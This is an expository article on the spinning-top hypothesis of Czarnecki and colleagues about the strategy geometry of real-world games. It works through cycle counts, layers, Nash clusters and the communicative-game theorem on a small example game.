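# The spinning-top geometry of real-world games and the structure of non-transitivity

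## The spinning-top claim and the game theory needed to follow it

According to the spinning-top hypothesis, the possible strategies for a competitive game such as Go or StarCraft form a shape like a spinning top, narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top. Each strategy is a point in the shape, and its height is its transitive strength, meaning how well it does overall. The width at any height is the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. Strategies cycle when, as in rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

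*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed the idea. All seven authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They posted the paper in April and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December. They argue informally that people keep playing a game because practice improves their results, so a good game needs some strategies that are plainly better than others. It also needs a variety of styles that do about equally well overall but have good and bad match-ups, as chess openings do. These match-ups create cycles. Stronger players leave fewer weaknesses open, so style should matter less towards the top. The same holds towards the bottom, because losing to everyone takes some precision and few strategies manage it.

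The "real world games" in the hypothesis are two-sided games that people actually play, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, Go and StarCraft II, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't fit the hypothesis because it has a cycle but no progression from weaker to stronger strategies. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it announces a proof that the geometry exists for a wide class of games, since the theorem concerns very long cycles. The full outline, including the narrow top, remains a hypothesis supported by experiments on nine games.

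The spinning-top claim grew out of a puzzle about how agents improve in games that contain cycles. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi and others at DeepMind studied how to rate players in such games, because a single rating per player predicts nothing in a game like rock-paper-scissors. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an agent learning by playing against itself can keep changing strategy without getting stronger, and they named StarCraft among the games where cycles often arise. Yet in January of the same year DeepMind (2019) announced AlphaStar, a neural network that played the full game of StarCraft II against professionals. AlphaStar had learned first from records of human games and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with wins as the reward). The full account of the system, *Grandmaster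 level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes a "diverse league" of strategies and counter-strategies that kept adapting to one another.

So methods that should fail in a purely cyclic game had worked in a game with many cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the cycles in such games are arranged in a particular way, and that a learner can get past them by training against enough different opponents.

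### Strategies and payoff matrices

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that includes a move for every situation that can come up. Even very small games have a huge number of strategies. Tic-Tac-Toe has only a few thousand legal positions, but a plan for the player who moves first must include one of nine opening squares and a reply to each of the eight squares the opponent might take next. Seven squares are free for each reply, so the player's first two moves alone allow 9 × 7⁸ plans, about 52 million. For the whole game, Czarnecki and colleagues give a total of about 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviourally different strategies for a player who must be ready to move first or second. This total counts plans as the same if they differ only in positions that their own moves prevent.

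A payoff matrix is a table with the result of every strategy against every other. For rock-paper-scissors it is tiny. Each entry is the result for the strategy named at the left of the row, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Paper scores 1 against rock, so rock must score −1 against paper. A game like this, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players choose from the same options with the same payoffs.

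Tic-Tac-Toe is not symmetric, because somebody has to move first. The usual repair is to have two strategies play twice, once from each side, and to average the results. If *g*(A, B) is the result for A when A moves first, the symmetric payoff is

*f*(A, B) = ½ [*g*(A, B) − *g*(B, A)].

If A wins when it moves first and loses when it moves second, the payoff is 0, a tie. If A wins the first game and draws the second, the payoff is ½. When results involve chance, the payoff is based on an average result instead of a single one. Balduzzi and colleagues, for example, use the probability of winning minus one half, so a 60% chance of winning becomes 0.1.

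Nobody can write out a table with 10⁵⁶⁷ rows, so researchers collect a few dozen or a few thousand strategies, play them against each other, and study the smaller table, called an empirical game. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a strategy that looks simply worse than another may belong to a cycle with a member missing from the sample. For example, if the sample contains only rock and paper, paper looks like the better strategy.

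### Transitive games and cycles

Strategy A beats strategy B when the payoff to A is above zero, by any margin. Leaving draws aside, A beats B whether it wins 51 games in 100 or all of them. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle is a set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Its length is the number of strategies in it, so rock, paper and scissors form a cycle of length three.

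Papers differ in how they use the word "transitive". Balduzzi and colleagues reserve it for a stricter condition, in which every strategy has a rating and the payoff is exactly the difference between the ratings of the two strategies played. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, call that condition "perfectly transitive". *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) distinguishes transitive games from "additive" ones in its title.

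A game can meet the weaker condition, which is about order alone, without meeting the stronger one. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but no set of ordinary chess-style ratings fits these numbers. Odds multiply under such ratings, so two steps at odds of 1.5 to 1 make 2.25 to 1, and A should beat C about 69% of the time. Fitting ratings to this game would leave an error that looks like non-transitivity, even though the game has no cycle. Only the weaker condition matters for counting cycles.

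### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

So far each strategy has been deterministic, or "pure". A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of several pure strategies, and the player draws one at random before the game. If **p** and **q** are the two players' lists of probabilities and *F* is the payoff matrix, the first player's average payoff is **p**ᵀ*F***q**. This is the sum of the payoffs for every pair of pure strategies, each multiplied by the probability that the pair comes up.

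In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option with probability one third averages zero against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. Balduzzi and colleagues use it in place of a best player in games that don't have one.

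The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. In rock-paper-scissors, the support of the equilibrium is all three options. If we add a fourth option, "forfeit", which loses to the other three and ties with itself, the equilibrium doesn't change. Forfeit is not in the support because playing it even occasionally lowers a player's expected payoff. The equilibrium's support therefore contains the strategies that are still worth playing against a fully prepared opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues built their own measure of height and width, the Nash cluster, from such supports.

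A best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it. The strategy's exploitability is how much that best response wins. Consider a player with a weakness for rock, who plays it half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Against this player:

- rock averages 0, since it ties with rock and its wins and losses cancel;
- paper averages ½ − ¼ = ¼;
- scissors averages −½ + ¼ = −¼.

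The best response is paper, and the exploitability is ¼. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and the even mixture has an exploitability of 0.

A player can win most of its games and still be highly exploitable. Against opponents who almost always play scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins nearly every game, yet is as exploitable as possible. Any measure of strength based on wins against a particular set of opponents always depends partly on who those opponents were.

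### Two reference games: the Elo game and the disc game

Two artificial games mark the extremes between which real ones fall. The first takes its name from the Elo system for rating chess players. In the Elo game each strategy *v* has a rating *r*(*v*), and the result depends on nothing except the difference in ratings:

P(*v* beats *w*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*r*(*v*) − *r*(*w*)))),

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. On the usual chess scale a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and it makes no difference whether the players stand at 1200 and 1000 or at 2800 and 2600. The stronger player is always the favourite, so cycles cannot occur. In the spinning-top picture the Elo game is a vertical line, all height and no width.

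The second is the disc game. Here a strategy is a point in a flat disc, with two coordinates, and the payoff to *v* = (*v*₁, *v*₂) against *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂) is

*v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

The formula equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from *v* to *w*, measured anticlockwise. Leaving out the centre, each point beats the points less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. For given distances, the margin is largest when the points are a quarter turn apart. Three points on the rim, 120° apart, make a game of rock-paper-scissors, and if the disc has radius 1, each win is worth about 0.87. The centre ties with everything, like the even mixture, and strategies further from it are more exploitable.

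In its usual form, the game has strategies spread evenly over the whole disc. Every strategy's wins and losses average out to exactly zero, which makes the game fully cyclic by Balduzzi and colleagues' definition. No strategy does better overall than any other, so the game has width but no height.

The same payoff rule can give a game with no cycles if the set of points is different, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues work out when this happens. If the points lie on one straight line that misses the centre, each point's position along the line is its rating, and the payoff is the difference between ratings. More generally, the strategies can be put in order if a rubber band stretched round all the points would leave the centre outside. Points at 0°, 30° and 60° are an example, since the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. Someone who sampled strategies only from that slice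 of the disc would find a ranking with no cycles, even though the game on the whole disc is entirely cyclic.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as hybrids, with a transitive part and a cyclic part. Disc games are useful for separating these parts. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain that any finite payoff matrix for a symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, in which every strategy has one pair of coordinates for each disc. Because every such matrix can be decomposed this way, the decomposition is not evidence that a game has the spinning-top shape, which also depends on where in the ranking the cyclic part sits.

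### Self-play and populations

Game-playing agents improve by repeatedly finding a strategy that does better against one or more opponents. The procedure that finds this strategy is called an oracle, and it is usually a long run of reinforcement learning. In self-play, the opponent is the agent's own latest version.

Self-play suits the Elo game very well. An agent that beats the latest version has a higher rating, so it is also the favourite against all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues add that an agent training against a much weaker opponent already wins almost every game, so a small improvement barely changes its results and it has little to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem by providing an opponent of equal strength.

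Self-play makes no lasting progress in rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Each time the agent switches to the move that beats its last opponent, it improves against that opponent, but after three switches it is back to its first move.

A crude model of a game with both height and width adds three upper strategies to the first game of rock-paper-scissors. The upper strategies beat one another in a cycle, and each beats all three lower ones. Self-play might find an upper strategy, but it might also cycle through the lower ones forever, because each lower strategy loses to another lower one. A learner that must beat all three lower strategies at once cannot cycle this way, because only the upper strategies beat all three.

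A stored set of opponents like this is called a population, and AlphaStar's league was a very elaborate one. The population's size matters. If it contains only rock and paper, a learner that needs to avoid losing to either can settle for lower paper and stop improving.

"Population-based training" is also the name of a method for tuning the settings of a training run, which Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2017. As *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes it, several learners train in parallel, and every so often the weaker ones copy the weights of the stronger ones and change some of the training settings, for instance by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. The learners don't need to play each other, because a common test decides which of them get copied. The aim is to find good settings during training instead of guessing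 them beforehand. Xu and colleagues used a version of this on language models, with eight learners at a time. On four sets of reasoning and tool-use tasks, it did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

The two meanings are easy to mix up because some well-known projects fit both. Xu and colleagues count AlphaStar and DeepMind's Quake III Capture the Flag agents among the successes of the tuning method, and in both projects the members of the population also played against one another. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves cite the 2017 paper when they write about training against a pool. But their argument that agents need a population is about the pool of opponents, and it doesn't depend on whether the learners' settings change during training.

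## Three ways to measure non-transitivity, worked on one small game

To check whether a game is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, researchers need to measure its width. Czarnecki and colleagues mostly do this by counting how many cycles of three pass through a strategy or how many strategies share its Nash cluster. They also define a simpler structure, the layer, which is easier to prove things about but rarely fits a real game.

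A game with five strategies is enough to show how each measure works. Top beats everyone, Bottom loses to everyone, and between them Rock, Paper and Scissors form the usual cycle:

| | Top | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

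This game is made up for illustration, and the calculations on it and its variants don't come from any of the papers.

### Counting cycles of three

The most obvious measure of non-transitivity is the length of the longest cycle. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, wanted this number for human chess, but finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. They counted cycles of length three instead, as Czarnecki and colleagues had done.

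The count starts from a table *A* with a 1 wherever the row's strategy beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *A* by itself gives *A*², whose entry in row X and column Y is the number of strategies that X beats and that beat Y. *A*³ counts chains of three wins, so its diagonal entry for X is the number of cycles of three that start and end at X.

No chain returns to Top because nobody beats it, and no chain leaves Bottom because it beats nobody. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, so each of these three gets a 1. The diagonal is therefore 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The diagonal counts each cycle once for each of its three members, so the number of cycles is the diagonal's sum divided by three, which is one here.

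Higher powers of *A* can overcount cycles because they include every chain that returns to its start, even one that repeats strategies along the way. The entry for Rock in *A*⁶ is 1 because one chain goes round the same three strategies twice, although a game with five strategies can't have a cycle of six.

Both Czarnecki and colleagues and Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that the method works only for length three, but this is too strict. A chain that revisits a strategy splits into two shorter round trips. Each needs at least three steps, since two strategies can't both beat each other, so the first false count comes at length six. *On 5-cycles and strong 5-subtournaments in a tournament of odd order n* (2024) relies on this for lengths three, four and five. (A tournament, in this branch of mathematics, is a set of players in which every pair has a winner.)

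From length six onwards, an exact count requires subtracting the false counts. Savchenko (2024), in *On the number of 8-cycles for two particular regular tournaments*, does this for length eight by going through every way a chain can revisit a strategy, which takes pages even for very regular tournaments. Approximating the count is easier. According to *Maximizing directed cycles in tournaments* (2026), with *n* strategies and a fixed length ℓ, the false counts grow no faster than *n*^(ℓ−1), while the number of real cycles can grow like *n*^ℓ. So the false counts hardly matter in a large table with many cycles.

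Checking only for cycles of three is enough to detect non-transitivity in a game without draws, because any such game with a cycle has a cycle of three. In a longer cycle, one of any two strategies that aren't next to each other must beat the other, and that win closes a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three. A game with draws may have only longer cycles. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A draws with C and B draws with D, the game has a cycle of four but none of three.

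Even without draws, the number of three-cycles is a poor guide to the number of longer ones. In one game, seven strategies sit in a circle and each beats the next three, like evenly spaced points on the rim of the disc game. In a second game on the same circle, each strategy beats the first, second and fourth after it. In both games, every strategy wins three of its six match-ups and there are 14 cycles of length three. But Savchenko's formulas give 28 cycles of length four and 28 of length five in the first game, against 21 and 42 in the second.

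A more serious limitation is how closely the count depends on wins. Savchenko quotes a formula from Kendall and Babington Smith for the total number of three-cycles, *c*₃, in a game without draws:

2*c*₃ = *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/6 − (the sum of each strategy's wins squared).

The five strategies have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. The squares of these numbers add up to 28 and the first term is 30, so *c*₃ = (30 − 28)/2 = 1, as before. The win totals alone therefore determine *c*₃. The diagonal of *A*³ also shows which strategies are in the cycles.

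Where three-cycles occur is also partly fixed in advance. Every three-cycle through a strategy X contains one strategy that X beats and one that beats X, so the number of three-cycles through X is at most its wins times its losses. Among 1,000 strategies, one with 500 wins and 499 losses can be in up to 249,500 three-cycles, while one with 989 wins and 10 losses can be in at most 9,890. A plot of three-cycles against share of wins therefore has to narrow towards all wins and all losses in any game. This narrowing is weak evidence for a spinning top unless it is sharper than the limit requires.

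### Layers

Czarnecki and colleagues define a *k*-layered Game of Skill as a game whose strategies can be divided into *k* groups, with every strategy in exactly one group, such that two conditions hold:

- every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in every lower layer;
- going down from the top, the layers never get smaller until some widest layer, and never get larger after it.

All the cycling then happens inside layers, and a strategy's height is simply the number of its layer.

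The example has layers {Top}, {Rock, Paper, Scissors} and {Bottom}, with sizes 1, 3 and 1. But {Top, Rock, Paper, Scissors} and {Bottom} also meet both conditions, and so does a single layer containing everything. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that every finite game has the one-layer version, which is useless. Even an hourglass-shaped game with layers of size 3, 1 and 3 qualifies once we merge the middle layer with one of its neighbours. So the definition alone doesn't exclude any finite game, and the layers worth looking at are the finest ones, which can't be divided further.

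If there are no draws, two strategies are in the same finest layer exactly when a chain of wins leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back.

First, no layering can split a group. If X were in a lower layer than Y and a chain of wins led from X to Y, then at some point in the chain a strategy from a lower layer would beat one from a higher layer, which the definition forbids.

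Second, the groups are layers. Suppose some member of group G beats some member of group H. If any member of H also beat a member of G, those two wins and the chains inside the groups would link every member of G and H in both directions, making them one group. So no member of H beats a member of G, and without draws, every member of G beats every member of H. A cycle of groups would likewise merge into one group, so the groups can be put in order from top to bottom.

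In a game without draws, the longest cycle is as long as the largest of the finest layers, which a computer can find quickly. This follows from a classical theorem about tournaments, which guarantees that if a group has at least three members and chains of wins lead from each member to every other, a single cycle runs through all of them. The NP-hardness that stopped Sanjaya and colleagues arises only when there are draws.

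Draws also make layers wider without adding any cycles. If Bottom drew with Rock, it could no longer be in a layer below Rock. The finest layers would then be {Top} and {Rock, Paper, Scissors, Bottom}, though the game would still have only one cycle. A single upset can merge all the layers into one. If Bottom beat Top, for example, chains of wins would connect all five strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that real games don't divide neatly into layers, so they introduced Nash clusters.

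### Nash clusters

Nash clustering replaces "every strategy beats every strategy" with a comparison between groups. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The strategies in its support form the first cluster.
2. Remove them, and find an equilibrium of the game between the strategies that are left. Its support is the next cluster.
3. Continue until no strategies remain.

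In the example, always playing Top is the only equilibrium, so {Top} is the first cluster. The remaining four strategies are rock-paper-scissors plus Bottom, which acts as a forfeit. The equilibrium is to play Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each, so those three form the second cluster and Bottom forms the last. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, the same as the layer sizes.

Some games have more than one equilibrium. If two strategies draw with each other and beat everyone else, a player can use either one or any mixture of the two, so the first cluster could have one member or two. Czarnecki and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy. The entropy of a mixed strategy **p** is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. In this example, the highest-entropy equilibrium plays each of the two strategies with probability 1/2, so both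 are in the cluster. Sanjaya and colleagues write this step as one optimisation problem, which is to maximise the entropy of **p** on condition that no pure strategy scores above zero against it. The problem has only one solution, so the clustering is unique.

In practice, a computer approximates the mixture. Czarnecki and colleagues ran their solver until the best response to the mixture won no more than 0.0001 on average. They note that the entropy rule may make the top of the shape "heavy", since an equilibrium with lower entropy would often have a smaller support. If anything, the rule works against their claim that the top is narrow.

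The size of a cluster shows roughly how many styles a player at that level needs to be safe from opponents at the same level or below, which a count of cycles does not show. A player who drops Scissors from the middle cluster and keeps only Rock and Paper will lose more than they win against Paper or against Scissors. Scores that reward this kind of diversity in training often start from the same equilibrium.

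"Needed" is a little too strong, because the entropy rule can include redundant strategies in a cluster. If we add an exact copy of Rock to the example, the highest-entropy mixture splits Rock's one-third probability equally between the two copies, and the cluster grows from three strategies to four without any new style. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point with two copies of scissors, and prefer a geometric description of a game that doesn't change when copies are added. Czarnecki and colleagues instead delete strategies with identical results before they start. This removes exact copies, but two strategies that draw with each other and do equally well elsewhere can still both be in a cluster when one would be enough.

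### Why earlier clusters never lose to later ones

For clusters to work as a measure of height, earlier clusters have to be better than later ones in some sense. The comparison that Czarnecki and colleagues use is relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2019. One player may use only strategies from group *G*, and the other only strategies from group *H*. Both choose the best mixtures they can, **p** and **q**, and the relative population performance is the average result for the first player:

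RPP(*G*, *H*) = **p**ᵀ*F*₍GH₎**q**,

where *F*₍GH₎ is the part of the payoff matrix with the rows of *G* and the columns of *H*. The value is the same whichever equilibrium the players use. Adding strategies to *G* can't lower it, since the first player is free to ignore them, and for the same reason adding strategies to *H* can't raise it.

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper is that RPP(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*) ≥ 0 whenever cluster *Cᵢ* comes before cluster *Cⱼ*. To prove this, let *Xᵢ* be the set of strategies left when the procedure forms *Cᵢ*, including *Cᵢ* itself and every later cluster.

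- Giving the second player all of *Xᵢ* instead of only *Cⱼ* can't help the first player, so RPP(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*) ≥ RPP(*Cᵢ*, *Xᵢ*).
- The equilibrium of the game on *Xᵢ* uses only strategies from *Cᵢ*. The first player therefore does as well with *Cᵢ* as with all of *Xᵢ*, and RPP(*Cᵢ*, *Xᵢ*) = RPP(*Xᵢ*, *Xᵢ*).
- When both players choose from the same group, the game is symmetric and its value is 0.

The theorem compares whole clusters, so a single strategy in a later cluster may still beat one in an earlier cluster. It also holds for every finite symmetric zero-sum game, including games that look nothing like a spinning top. Being able to order the clusters is therefore no more evidence of that shape than being able to decompose the game into disc games, and the evidence has to come from the clusters' sizes.

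Computing relative population performance means solving a new game for every pair of clusters. Sanjaya and colleagues avoid this by keeping the mixture that produced each cluster and playing these mixtures against each other. They prove that earlier clusters never lose to later ones under this rule either. A cluster's height can then be defined as the share of other clusters it beats. In the example, the heights are 1, ½ and 0 and the widths are 1, 3 and 1, so the game has the spinning-top shape, widest in the middle.

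### One changed result

Now let Scissors beat Top, and leave everything else as it was.

**Cycles.** Top beats Rock, Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats Top, so there is now a second cycle of three. Rock and Scissors are in both cycles, Top is only in the new one and Paper is only in the old one, so the diagonal of *A*³ becomes 1, 2, 1, 2, 0 for Top, Rock, Paper, Scissors and Bottom. The win totals are now 3, 2, 2, 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 26. The formula therefore gives 2*c*₃ = 30 − 26 = 4, which confirms that there are two cycles.

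**Layers.** Top beats Paper, Paper beats Rock, Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats Top. These wins form a cycle through all four strategies, so the finest layers are {Top, Rock, Paper, Scissors} and {Bottom}, with sizes 4 and 1.

**Clusters.** The only equilibrium is to play Top, Rock and Scissors a third of the time each. No strategy gains against this mixture: Top, Rock and Scissors each average zero, Paper averages −⅓ because it loses to Top and Scissors and beats Rock, and Bottom averages −1. The first cluster is therefore {Top, Rock, Scissors}. Paper beats Bottom, so the second cluster is {Paper} and the third is {Bottom}.

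| | Wins | Cycles of three | Size of its layer | Size of its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Scissors | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rock | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Paper | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By cluster size, the game is now widest at the top, with sizes 3, 1 and 1, so it no longer has the spinning-top shape. Strategies with three wins and strategies with two wins are both in 1.5 three-cycles on average, so by cycle count the game is equally wide at those two heights. The layers, with sizes 4 and 1, are also widest at the top, but they still satisfy Czarnecki and colleagues' definition of a layered Game of Skill, which allows the first layer to be the widest.

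Paper shows the difference between the measures most clearly, because it is in as many three-cycles as Top but is alone in its cluster. Its cycle runs through Rock and Scissors, which are now in the cluster above, and cluster sizes don't reflect cycles that span clusters. Although Paper beats Rock, the theorem still holds, because a player who can choose any strategy in the first cluster can always beat Paper with Top or Scissors, which gives a relative population performance of 1. The shortcut of Sanjaya and colleagues gives ⅓ because it fixes the first cluster at its equal mixture.

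The size of the upset doesn't affect the width. Suppose Scissors beats Top only 51 times in 100, for a payoff of 0.02. The equilibrium then assigns a probability of about 49.5% each to Top and Scissors and about 1% to Rock, so the first cluster still has three members.

Margins can still change which strategies are in a cluster, whereas cycle counts and layers depend only on who beats whom. For example, in the version where Scissors always beats Top, we can let Top and Scissors each beat Paper by 0.1 instead of 1. Every match-up keeps the same winner, but Paper now scores well above zero against the equal mixture of Top, Rock and Scissors, so that mixture is no longer an equilibrium. The new equilibrium plays Paper and Scissors each ten times as often as Rock and never plays Top. Top drops to the second cluster, even though it wins three of its four match-ups and Rock and Paper win only two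 each.

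## The case for the shape: why games with many moves contain very long cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues give two reasons to expect the spinning-top shape before anyone measures a game. An informal argument about why people bother to play supports the whole outline, while a theorem about games that last for many moves supports only the width.

### What makes a game worth playing

In the informal argument, the top's height comes from the rewards of practice and its width from the variety of styles, which matters less as players fix their weaknesses. In Tic-Tac-Toe, style can stop mattering entirely, since two players who never make a mistake always draw, whatever opening they prefer.

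The shape also narrows at the bottom, because losing to everyone takes skill. A careless player will sometimes beat another careless player. Someone who wants to lose at Tic-Tac-Toe has to avoid making a line by accident and steer the opponent into making one. This is the same task as playing well at misère Tic-Tac-Toe, in which completing a line loses, and it takes as much foresight as playing to win.

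Games that allow resignation show the narrowing clearly. The worst strategy in Go is to resign on the first turn, and there is only one way to do that. Playing one stone and resigning on the next turn is hardly better, but the stone can go on any of 361 points. The number of such strategies grows rapidly with each further move before the resignation.

An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues doubted that this lower half matters. The reviewer wrote that nobody builds agents to lose and that a random player might be a more realistic floor. In that case, the players we meet would fill only the part of the shape above random play. The reviewer also found the hypothesis unsurprising and had trouble imagining a game of skill with any other shape, such as an hourglass with many ways to be good or terrible but few to be mediocre.

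In reply to the reviews, Czarnecki and colleagues said that they expect interesting two-player games to have this shape, but don't claim that every game with this shape is interesting. They also agreed to state that the shape may not carry over to strategic interactions outside such games. Even within those limits, the argument from enjoyment doesn't indicate how wide a game might be, whereas the theorem does, at least for the widest part.

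### Sending messages with moves

A choice between two moves can carry one bit of information, and a choice among *k* moves can carry log₂ *k* bits. The bits from successive moves add up, and *n* bits are enough to tell 2ⁿ messages apart.

Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits before the game reaches a position from which one of them can no longer win. A win counts as possible if any sequence of legal moves leads to it, even moves no sensible player would make. In chess, White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 legal replies, and either side can still win after any pair of them, so one move each is enough to make chess at least log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits communicative.

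Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper is that an *n*-bit communicative game contains every possible pattern of results among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number). We can fill in a table of wins, draws and losses however we like, as long as one player's win is the other's loss, and the game will have a set of pure strategies that produce exactly that table. The proof constructs them:

1. Number the rows of the table and create one strategy for each number.
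2. Each strategy uses its early moves to send its own number, and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Both strategies contain a copy of the table, so both now look up who is meant to win.
4. They play on to that result. To make sure that they head for the same ending, both follow the first sequence of moves, in some fixed alphabetical order, that leads to it.

Three chess players could reproduce rock-paper-scissors by using their first moves to identify themselves. Rock always begins by moving the a-pawn, Paper the b-pawn and Scissors the c-pawn, whether they have White or Black. When Rock meets Paper, both know after one move each that Rock has to lose, and Rock deliberately allows checkmate. Each side has 20 possible first moves, so the same method works for 20 players and any table of results between them.

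Since the table can be anything, we can let strategy 1 beat strategy 2, strategy 2 beat strategy 3, and so on up to the last, which beats strategy 1. This cycle contains 2ⁿ strategies, so each extra bit doubles its length. No layering can split a cycle, so the game must have a layer with at least 2ⁿ strategies.

### How long the cycles are

For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues estimate at least 1,000 bits. The board has 361 points. If we leave the centre empty and split the rest in half, each player has 180 points to fill, one stone per turn. A player encodes the message in the order of the stones, with 180 choices for the first, 179 for the second and so on. This gives log₂(180!), or about 1,094 bits, so their estimate is conservative.

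Neither player captures anything in the first 360 moves, because each half still borders on an empty point. The board then always looks the same, and it is Black's turn. If Black loses according to the table, Black resigns. Otherwise Black plays in the centre, which fills White's last free point and captures all 180 white stones. With 1,000 bits, the cycle has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰¹.

Video games allow even longer messages. Suppose two characters meet and make tiny turns to the left or right, 60 times a second, without losing sight of each other. At one bit per turn, ten minutes are enough for 60 × 60 × 10 = 36,000 bits. This estimate leaves no time for the fight, but it also ignores every other action the players could use as a signal. Czarnecki and colleagues told a reviewer that they had assumed 15 actions a second, the rate in DeepMind's Quake III project, but the published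 estimate uses 60. The slower rate would give 9,000 bits, which makes little difference to the argument.

For small games, a computer can calculate *n* by working backwards from the end. A position counts as zero bits once one side can no longer win. In any earlier position, the player to move uses a set of moves as signals. If the set has *k* moves, the player sends log₂ *k* bits now, plus the number that can still be sent after whichever move in the set leaves the fewest. The computer picks the set with the highest total.

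Using more moves as signals can reduce the total number of bits a player can send. Suppose a player has four moves, two that allow 3 more bits and two that allow only 1. Using all four gives log₂ 4 + 1 = 3 bits, but using only the better two gives log₂ 2 + 3 = 4. The computer repeats this calculation, working backward to the starting position, and *n* is the smaller of the two players' totals there.

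For Tic-Tac-Toe, the calculation gives n = 5.58 bits, from which Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that every table with 47 strategies occurs in the game. The right number is almost certainly 48. The calculation only adds logarithms of whole numbers, so 2ⁿ must be a whole number, and log₂ 48 is 5.585. Either way, the cycle is tiny compared with the game's 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues repeated the calculation for Tic-Tac-Toe players of different strengths, who search a fixed number of moves ahead, from none to nine, and follow the result. Deeper search leaves fewer free choices to signal with, and the guaranteed cycle length dropped rapidly as the depth increased. Limiting the first move, for instance to the centre square, changed the shape similarly.

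This is the closest the theory comes to showing a narrow top, and it covers all the strategies of each type instead of a sample. But the theorem only gives a minimum cycle length, which can fall while the cycles themselves stay just as long. The calculation also can't show the narrowing at the bottom, because it runs from no search to perfect play and doesn't include players who try to lose.

### How much the theorem misses

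Czarnecki and colleagues invented a small game, the Parity Game, for which the minimum is far too low. Both players can see a single number, which starts at 0. On each turn, a player can switch it between 0 and 1, leave it alone, or end the game by naming it. The player who names it wins if they are correct and loses otherwise. Players must name it on their last turn.

On each turn except the last, a player can send one bit by switching or not switching. With three turns per player, the game is therefore 2-bit communicative, and the theorem guarantees only that every table with four strategies occurs. Four strategies can form at most two cycles of three. But Czarnecki and colleagues analysed all 161 strategies they counted in this game, without sampling, and found hundreds of cycles, Nash clusters of up to 40 strategies, and the spinning-top shape.

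The Parity Game has the shape but offers little to enjoy, since whoever moves first can name the 0 at once and win. This doesn't contradict the claim, which is only that interesting games have the shape, but it means that finding the shape is weak evidence that a game has any depth.

### Players who lose on purpose

The NeurIPS reviewers didn't dispute the proof. The decision on the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues describes it as borderline and gives its new perspective as the reason for accepting it, though one reviewer was still opposed. The most detailed criticism came from a reviewer who liked the paper and became more positive after reading the authors' reply.

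This reviewer pointed out that the strategies in the proof use the first part of the game to determine which of them should win, and then the other loses on purpose. Human players have styles with good and bad match-ups, but they don't resign because of their opponent's opening move. The cycles in the theorem are therefore different from those in the argument about enjoyable games, even though both count as width.

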